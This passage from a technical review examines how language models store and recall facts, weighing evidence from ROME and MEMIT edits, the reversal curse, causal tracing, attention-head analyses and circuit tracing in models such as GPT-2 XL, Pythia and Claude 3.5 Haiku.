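The result is 1 if every prompt has the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, the results for the grammar tests were between 0.55 and 0.67, within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for factual relations, and the neurons for both were mostly in the top layers. But according to the paper's appendix, the grammar results in GPT-2 were between 0.15 and 0.24, while the result for every factual relation was at least 0.27. Facts had more consistent patterns than grammar in GPT-2, so the case for a shared mechanism depends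 on which model is tested.

Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on grammar in GPT-2 XL. For facts, MLP layers matter early and attention matters late. For subject-verb agreement, as in "The key to the cabinets is", the MLP effects were strongest in layers 30 to 35, after the attention effects had peaked at around layer 25. They conclude that the division of labour between MLP layers and attention is less stable than Meng and colleagues thought, and note that many individual facts don't show it either. Yet a difference between facts and grammar also supports tracing, since a method that produced the same map for everything would show nothing specific to facts. One of Niu and colleagues' example maps is also hard to interpret, because the probability of the correct noun varies only between about 0.00005 and 0.00006.

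### Symmetry and synonyms

ROME can edit GPT-2 XL to change the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome. Niu and colleagues expect an edit of the model's knowledge to be symmetric, so that the model also completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". After the edit, GPT-2 XL still completed that prompt with "Italy", and it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa".

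They also expect an edit to still work when the prompt uses a synonym. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's completion of "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer", the model still recommended a dentist when the prompt had "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" instead of "toothache".

Larger tests used 937 facts about capitals and 568 about people's fields of work. In the second set, an edit might change Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics. The test is whether the model then gives "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" when prompted for his occupation.

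| Percentage of successes after a ROME edit | GPT-2 XL, edited prompt | GPT-2 XL, test prompt | LLaMA-2 7B, edited prompt | LLaMA-2 7B, test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, editing "Ottawa is the capital of" | 96.4 | 23.7 | 100 | 33.4 |
| Symmetry, editing "The capital of Canada is" | 99.8 | 25.2 | 100 | 33.6 |
| Synonym, editing the field of work | 99.8 | 52.4 | 100 | 58.4 |

The symmetry scores are very low, especially since a success only requires the new answer to be more likely than the old one. The results don't include scores for unedited models, which might already have preferred the "new" answer in some cases.

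ROME is unlikely to pass this test because its edits work in only one direction. The test also requires more than the edit implies. Rome could be the capital of both Canada and Italy, so "Italy" could be a reasonable answer. The model fails more clearly by still treating Ottawa as Canada's capital.

The toothache example replaces the subject with "tooth pain", which changes the key. The test on fields of work replaces the answer with "linguist" and keeps the subject's name, so its synonym scores don't measure how often an edit fails when the subject has another name. Cohen and colleagues tested that and found that edits usually applied to aliases. Aliases often share a word with the original name, which makes their test easier, but the result is still evidence against the idea that ROME's edits generally apply only to one exact string.

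### Facts that models learn in one direction

The failure on symmetry is weaker evidence against ROME because models often can't reverse the facts they learn in training either. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that, when given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random word. Other celebrities appeared only with the description first, so the researchers could test both directions.

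The reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, according to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. The researchers reduced it by also training on reversed text that kept names intact.

The training objective also affects whether a model can answer reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% of them right, while Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, got none.

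Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that a model that passes the reversal test has a single record of the fact that it can use in either direction. They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods in which the model also has to fill in hidden words. Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. Next-token models scored near 0% on the reversed test facts. On the celebrity facts, a BERT model trained to fill in blanks scored 86.4%, and a Gemma model trained with hidden words in its context scored 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero if the training never hid the celebrity's name, so the models learned to produce the name from the description only if they had been trained to predict names.

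They then compared the activations of MLP neurons when a model was about to answer a question in each direction. The activations for the two directions of one fact were far apart, and a linear classifier often couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this as two separate entries, though they note that a nonlinear connection between the two directions could exist. The evidence is limited because they measured the activations where the model predicts the answer. The two answers are different words, so the activations would probably differ even if both answers came from one shared record.

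Failing the symmetry test doesn't show that a ROME edit is shallower than an ordinary fact, because ordinary training often produces the same asymmetry. Meng and colleagues may be right that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. Ottawa and Canada appear together in both orders in ordinary text, so a model can learn the fact in both directions, and an edit to one direction leaves the other in place. Still, separate storage is a problem for anyone who treats the triple as the unit of storage, since (Canada, capital, Ottawa) is the same fact in either direction.

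Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. If knowledge must work in both directions and survive any change of synonym, much of what a model learns in training may not count as knowledge either. In that case, the conclusion is partly about what "knowledge" means, and the label doesn't distinguish edited facts from trained ones. The alias results also suggest that an edit often changes more than a link between particular words. There is good evidence that ROME's edits depend too much on wording and direction, but weaker evidence about what MLP layers contain, because a crude edit can have these faults even when the knowledge it targets does not.

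### Negated statements and true-or-false questions

Negation tests more directly whether the edit is an association between words. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* compares "is" and "is not" edits across nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME, with 2,000 edits each. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, after editing with MEMIT, produced exactly the edited word, such as "English" for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue.

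| Edit | Test prompt | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
| "is not" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| "is not" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

The apparent contradiction in the second row is hard to interpret without a score for the unedited model. Darrieux was French, so "is not English" is true, and an unedited model might well write it. The low Wiki-Counterfact figure, which is similar for all nine methods, also shows that edited models don't always repeat the word after "not".

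The last row is harder to excuse, because someone who hears that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English has no reason to say that it is. The edited model makes this kind of error in 81.5% of the CounterFact cases. This is probably because the key comes from the subject's name, which appears before "not", so both kinds of edit attach a new value to nearly the same key. The search for that value makes "English" likely after "is not" and doesn't make it less likely after "is".

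The other test asks the edited model whether a statement is true or false, so the right answer is "true" or "false" rather than the edited word. After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Llama 3 accepted 64.6% of the new statements as true, but it gave the new answer 98.2% of the time when completing the sentence. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 37.3% and 93.4%.

These acceptance rates are probably too low, because the paper leaves out statements that the model accepted both before and after editing but keeps those it accepted before and rejected after. The remaining successes are all cases where the model changed its verdict from false to true. So in Llama 3, the edit often affects a judgement and not just the next word. But a strong link between "Darrieux" and "English" might be enough to make the model judge the sentence true, or 2,000 edits might make it more likely to say "true" in general.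 Asking whether her mother tongue is German would help to rule out the second possibility.

### Whether the old answer comes back

If an edit only adds a strong new association, the old fact may still be available. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* by adding text before the question. They edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump as president instead of Joe Biden, and it answered Trump when asked directly. It went back to Biden when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt. They call this superficial editing.

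The table gives the percentage of CounterFact cases in which the edited Llama 3 returned to the old answer, for each of three kinds of added text.

| Added text | ROME | Corrected ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia summary of the old answer | 55.0 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 72.5 |
| The old answer, repeated | 61.7 | 64.4 | 40.2 | 68.2 |
| A question that names the old answer | 38.4 | 40.5 | 37.2 | 34.5 |

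ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all scored 100% on efficacy in these tests, so the usual score does not detect the problem. However, the reported rates of the old answer returning are higher than ordinary edits would produce, because Xie and colleagues first edited the model with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and kept only cases in which the old answer came back after at least one of them.

The added text also contains the old answer, so Llama may be repeating "Joe Biden" because the name has just appeared in the prompt, the same recency bias that may affect CounterFact+. A useful control would put a different wrong answer in the question, such as another politician's name. If the model repeated that name just as often, its return to Biden would be poor evidence that the old fact had survived.

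The study's analysis of the network doesn't settle this. Xie and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads intermediate states as if they were the model's final state, to see which answer each state favoured. At the last subject token, the added text made the new answer less prominent in roughly layers 5 to 15, but it still ranked above the old answer. The old answer became dominant only in later layers, at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads wrote it into the residual stream. When the researchers zeroed those heads after a ROME edit, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%.

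They say that these heads encode the original knowledge. The heads clearly help bring back the old answer, but attention moves information from earlier tokens, which here include the old answer. Zhang and Nanda's study of GPT-2 small involved heads that do this with names. So these heads may be copying "Joe Biden" from the question without storing anything about the presidency.

The weaker new answer at the subject's name may be due more to the edit than to the old fact. ROME computes its key with at most about ten tokens of random text before the name, whereas an encyclopedia summary is much longer and closely related to the subject. If the summary changes the activations at the name, the edited layer will return less of the new value. The edit would then be fragile whether or not the old fact is still in the model.

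### Undoing an edit without the original weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for the old answer without putting it in the prompt. They wanted a defence against malicious edits that works even if nobody knows which fact someone changed or has a copy of the original model. Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

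$$\hat W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

ROME adds one rank-one matrix to $W_{proj}$. If this addition is large enough, it should appear among the first few pieces, and deleting them should remove the edit. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece was almost the same as ROME's addition, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces.

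| Model | Pieces deleted | Original next token returns | New answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | 87.1% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 1 | 32.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 5.5% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 31.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The deletions did little other harm. In GPT-2 XL, deleting 15 pieces reduced the average KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the repaired model's from 6.04 to 0.009. Llama 3 did as well on six language tasks after the repair as before it.

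The original next token isn't always a fact. For "Last Comic Standing was released on", GPT-2 XL originally continued with "DVD in the US", so restoring that continuation doesn't show whether the model had stored the show's network. But in other cases a fact was restored, such as the Hellenic Army's headquarters being in Athens, which an edit had changed to Glasgow.

This is better evidence that the old answer survives than the return of Biden was, since nothing in the prompt supplies that answer. The reversal is unsurprising given ROME's formula, because removing what the edit added restores the layer's old value. The same would happen if the old answer came from a different layer and the edit had outweighed it, so we can't use the reversal to locate the old fact.

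The new answer is also unusually easy to find in the weights. Youssef and colleagues collected 600 matrices edited by ROME, each with one new fact. They inserted each matrix into a model and trained another part of the network to output the new answer from the same meaningless input each time. On edits not used in training, the model's output was correct 99.4% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. Accuracy was nearly as high on relations that hadn't appeared in training.

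Part of this success comes from having only one recent edit to find, whereas a trained matrix may contribute to thousands of facts. But edited matrices also behaved differently from unedited ones on unrelated text. When the researchers deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and had GPT-J continue passages from Wikipedia, the edited model averaged 2.46 different continuations per passage, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. ROME's addition is therefore distinguishable from what training put in the same matrix, so it is doubtful evidence of how the model stored the original fact.

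## Evidence about fact recall that does not rely on editing

Because a successful edit is weak evidence of where the old answer came from, researchers have also studied how the unedited model produces that answer, by blocking parts of the computation or reading its intermediate states. Like causal tracing, these methods work on activations, so they can't prove that particular weights store a fact. But they don't insert a new answer, so their results can't come from a new vector outweighing the old one.

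### How the subject and relation reach the final token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J as the models answered about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, all of which they got right. (Geva also led the 2020 study of MLP layers as memories.) Whatever the final token receives about the subject must arrive through attention. The weight that position *r* gives to position *c* is

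$$A_{rc} = \frac{e^{s_{rc}}}{\sum_{j \le r} e^{s_{rj}}}$$

where *s* is a score for how well the two positions match. Setting $s_{rc}$ to −∞ makes the weight zero and cuts the connection. The researchers cut connections in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the final token receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

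These figures are somewhat too high, because both models perform worse without access to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When the researchers left that token connected, the two peaks remained but the effects were smaller. Blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%, and in GPT-J the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues also let the final token attend to only one token of the subject's name. The model usually made the same prediction when this was the last subject token, but the prediction's probability fell by 50% to 100% when it was an earlier one. This is good evidence for the part of the 2022 hypothesis about the last subject token, because the experiment uses neither noisy names nor edits.

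### What the MLP layers add to the name

Geva and colleagues examined what information about a subject is present in the model's state at the last token of the subject's name. They converted that state into word scores, took the top 50 tokens, and calculated the share that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In GPT-2 XL, the share was only 4.1% for the average embedding of the name's tokens, but it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

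They then set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at that token to zero, ten layers at a time. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This again agrees with the 2022 hypothesis that MLP layers build up information about the subject, but it suggests that the early layers matter more than causal tracing indicated.

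However, a related word doesn't always reflect a fact about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". As with the freezing experiment in causal tracing, the early MLP layers may be needed mainly to work out who the name refers to.

### Facts in attention heads

The state at "Needle" may contain dozens of words related to the tower, and the model has to pick one. To find the layer that does this, Geva and colleagues converted each attention and MLP output at the final token into word scores. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention output had the model's eventual answer as its top word on 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP outputs. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when the researchers blocked attention to the subject, and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other words.

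When the answer ranked first in an attention output, its average rank in the subject's own state was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so attention does more than copy the most prominent word.

Some of the knowledge may be stored in the attention weights. For each head, the researchers calculated which words it would promote if it received a given token's embedding. In 30.2% of the cases where attention had produced the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that linked a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. For example, one head linked "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads contained such links, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

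This conflicts with the claim that facts are stored in the MLP layers rather than in attention. But the calculation is approximate because it uses the raw embedding, whereas a real head receives the state that earlier layers have built up. Many of the links are also between words that simply go together, such as "Finnish" and "Finland", or "Chicago" and "Illinois". It's reasonable to conclude that attention contributes to some facts, but not that it stores as much as the MLP layers do.

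An edited fact can emerge at an earlier layer than the original. Benz and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born. In the unedited model, "South" (for South Africa) became the top intermediate prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the country to Germany, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. This is a single example, but it fits the other signs that ROME's new value is unusually strong.

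### Looking up an athlete's sport

The share of related words can't show how an MLP layer gets from a name to a fact. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding* (2023). They studied a simple kind of fact, whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the 32-layer model Pythia 2.8B could name.

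The researchers first removed everything the model didn't need for this task. For "Michael Jordan", attention in layers 0 and 1 brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a state from which the sport can be read, and later attention heads carry the sport to the final token. One head in layer 16 was especially important. When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then also removed the words before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was still 85% if they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% if they included more MLP layers.

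So the early MLP layers can retrieve an athlete's sport at the last token of the name, without information about which fact the prompt will require. This demonstrates the mechanism in the 2022 hypothesis more directly than an edit does, though for only one kind of fact.

It was harder to work out how the five layers do this. They can't just add up evidence from a person's first and last names, since knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball shouldn't imply anything about a Michael Duncan. The simplest solution would be neurons that each respond to a particular combination of names and supply everything the model knows about that person. The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of this idea.

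If it were right, the layers should work independently. But cutting the connections between them hurt performance, especially the connections from layer 2.

The researchers also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his sport, team and shirt number, they replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average over all the athletes. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The only two facts with a moderate correlation were the year he joined the NBA and the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years.

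Finally, the neurons that pass the sport on to the head in layer 16 should be the ones that combine the names. For a neuron with average activation *E*, the researchers measured

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither name})$$

A neuron scores 1 if its activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else, but it scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 if it adds 1 for each matching name. The typical neuron's nonlinearity produced only about 23% of its score. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

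The second result seems to conflict with Yona and colleagues' discovery of single neurons that affect everything a model recalls about Barack Obama, but the models differ, and Yona and colleagues intervened much more forcefully. On its own, the second result would also be compatible with Dai and colleagues' proposal that each fact has a few dedicated neurons, but the most striking neuron the Google DeepMind team found doesn't fit that description.

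This neuron, in layer 5, is more active for a baseball player than for an athlete from another sport in 89.3% of such pairs. When the researchers fixed its activation at the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. That is a large effect for one neuron, but the model would still usually answer "baseball". Because the neuron responds to many different players, it can't be where the model stores the sport of any one of them. It also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in the heading "External Links".

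The researchers then tried a two-stage explanation, in which the first layers scramble each full name into a code unlike any other and later layers look up the code. But the sport became easier to read fairly steadily from layer to layer, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5, whereas it would have been unreadable in the first stage if that stage only scrambled names. A mixture of scrambling and lookup could still be right, but the researchers couldn't find a good way to test it, and they consider their attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure.

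Their failure makes it seem unlikely that Pythia stores an athlete's sport in a single layer or a handful of neurons, though it doesn't prove that the layers have no simpler structure. Meng and colleagues had proposed a range of layers, so the failure weakens their account less than it weakens Dai and colleagues'.

### Answers as sums

Even with the sport available at the end of the name, the model must still determine that the answer should be a sport. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied this later step in Pythia 2.8B. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, they could estimate how much each one directly raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, they also separated the contribution of the subject's tokens from that of the relation's tokens.

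Four kinds of component raised the score of the right answer. Subject heads take facts from the subject, relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the type the prompt asks for, and mixed heads do both. Like relation heads, the MLP layers at the final token raise the scores of a whole class of answers. The table uses invented scores to show how these contributions could add up for "The Colosseum is in the country of".

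| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers at the final token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The model outputs "Italy" because it's the only answer that fits both the Colosseum and the word "country". The subject heads alone can't distinguish "Italy" from "Rome", and the relation heads alone can't distinguish it from "Spain".

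Subject heads can promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raised the score of "basketball". Relation heads raised the scores of much the same countries whatever the subject was. Chughtai and colleagues used a small handwritten dataset, and their early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

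If answers are sums like this, a component can raise the probability of "Italy" without storing anything about the Colosseum. This may explain why many of the neurons that Dai and colleagues found at BERT's blank were shared between facts with the same relation. It may also help explain why ROME damages other facts about the same subject. If some heads extract the subject's city even when the prompt is about something else, they would pass on an edited city too, although nobody has tested this directly.

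The additive account may also explain the reversal curse. The path from "Colosseum" to "Italy" starts with MLP layers that respond to "Colosseum" and ends with heads that produce "Italy". Strengthening that path wouldn't create one from "Italy" to "Colosseum". Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) extends the account to facts that change over time, where the subject and relation alone don't determine the answer. It studies prompts that specify a year in four open-weight models. The year affects the answer by two routes: it changes the state at the last subject token, and it reaches the final token directly, where MLP layers use it to favour the answer that was correct for that year. The two effects are additive, and both contribute on most prompts.

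### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Neurons are awkward units of analysis because many of them respond to unrelated things, as the baseball neuron does. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers using learned features in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and the researchers can label many of them from the text that activates them. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features affect one another and the answer.

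In an 18-layer model, the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two main paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and the other led from the name to features for basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path. This is the same additive pattern, found with a different method. Even with features as the units of analysis, the lookup at "Jordan" was complicated. The researchers found a mix of features there, including some for other celebrities and one that was more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

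Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model produced other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output became "Sacramento".

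The replacement is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, since "Sacramento" is the right answer for California, which the prompt doesn't mention. But the graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Arora and colleagues' later study of Llama traced the same kind of question using ordinary neurons, so the intermediate step doesn't depend on the learned features.

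Lindsey and colleagues also found that recognizing a name is partly separate from knowing a particular fact about the person. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress other features that make the model decline to answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write, and some of the familiar-name features were active. This is another reason not to assume that a unit that responds to a subject stores what the model can say about it.

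Feature graphs are better at showing the steps of recall than at locating facts in weights. Each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of every later layer, so a single feature may stand for work that the real model does in several layers. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given and don't explain how they arise. For the 18-layer model, the network built from features matched the original's next token on only half of a set of test prompts. In Haiku, the researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

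### How concentrated the knowledge is

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes something close to the three-step account as the standard view, with additive recall as a refinement. Researchers disagree more about how narrow a range of layers a fact depends on, and about whether the account fits every model equally well. Choe and colleagues doubt that it fits Qwen as well as other models.

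*Look Before You Leap* (2026) assumes that fact recall is fairly concentrated in certain layers. It switches off MLP layers in a sliding window, finds the span that matters most for words that state facts, and uses that span to steer the model towards factual answers. MLP layers had a stronger effect on these words than attention did, and separated them better from grammatical words. But a sliding window can only select neighbouring layers, even if the important ones are scattered.

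Hochman and colleagues found small sets of layers that were enough for an answer. These sets often skipped layers and differed between facts, though one layer could serve many facts. They conclude that no single layer or range of layers is responsible for a given fact. This can be consistent with the sliding-window result, because a span of layers can matter most on average even if each fact needs only some of the layers in it and a few outside it.

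Researchers usually found a second route to the same answer, and models seem to need to look up a fact in later layers when it comes second in a chain. Both findings make it doubtful that a model stores only one copy of each fact. But they don't prove that it stores two, because both routes could depend on the same weights in a layer they share, or each could hold only part of the information.

Another approach is to teach a model new facts and see which layers learn them best. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained small added matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, either in all 32 layers or in only eight early, middle or late layers. Unlike ROME, this method does not search for a target vector. Training all the layers worked best, with 89.6% accuracy on direct and reworded questions about the new facts and 82.0% on questions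 that required the model to generalize. Of the eight-layer versions, the late one did best and the early one did poorly.

Facts are probably easiest to learn in the late layers because a short course of training can most easily change the answer close to the output. The model is less likely to store its other facts there, since the blocking experiments and the work on athletes point to the early and middle layers. These trained facts therefore call for the same caution as ROME's edits.
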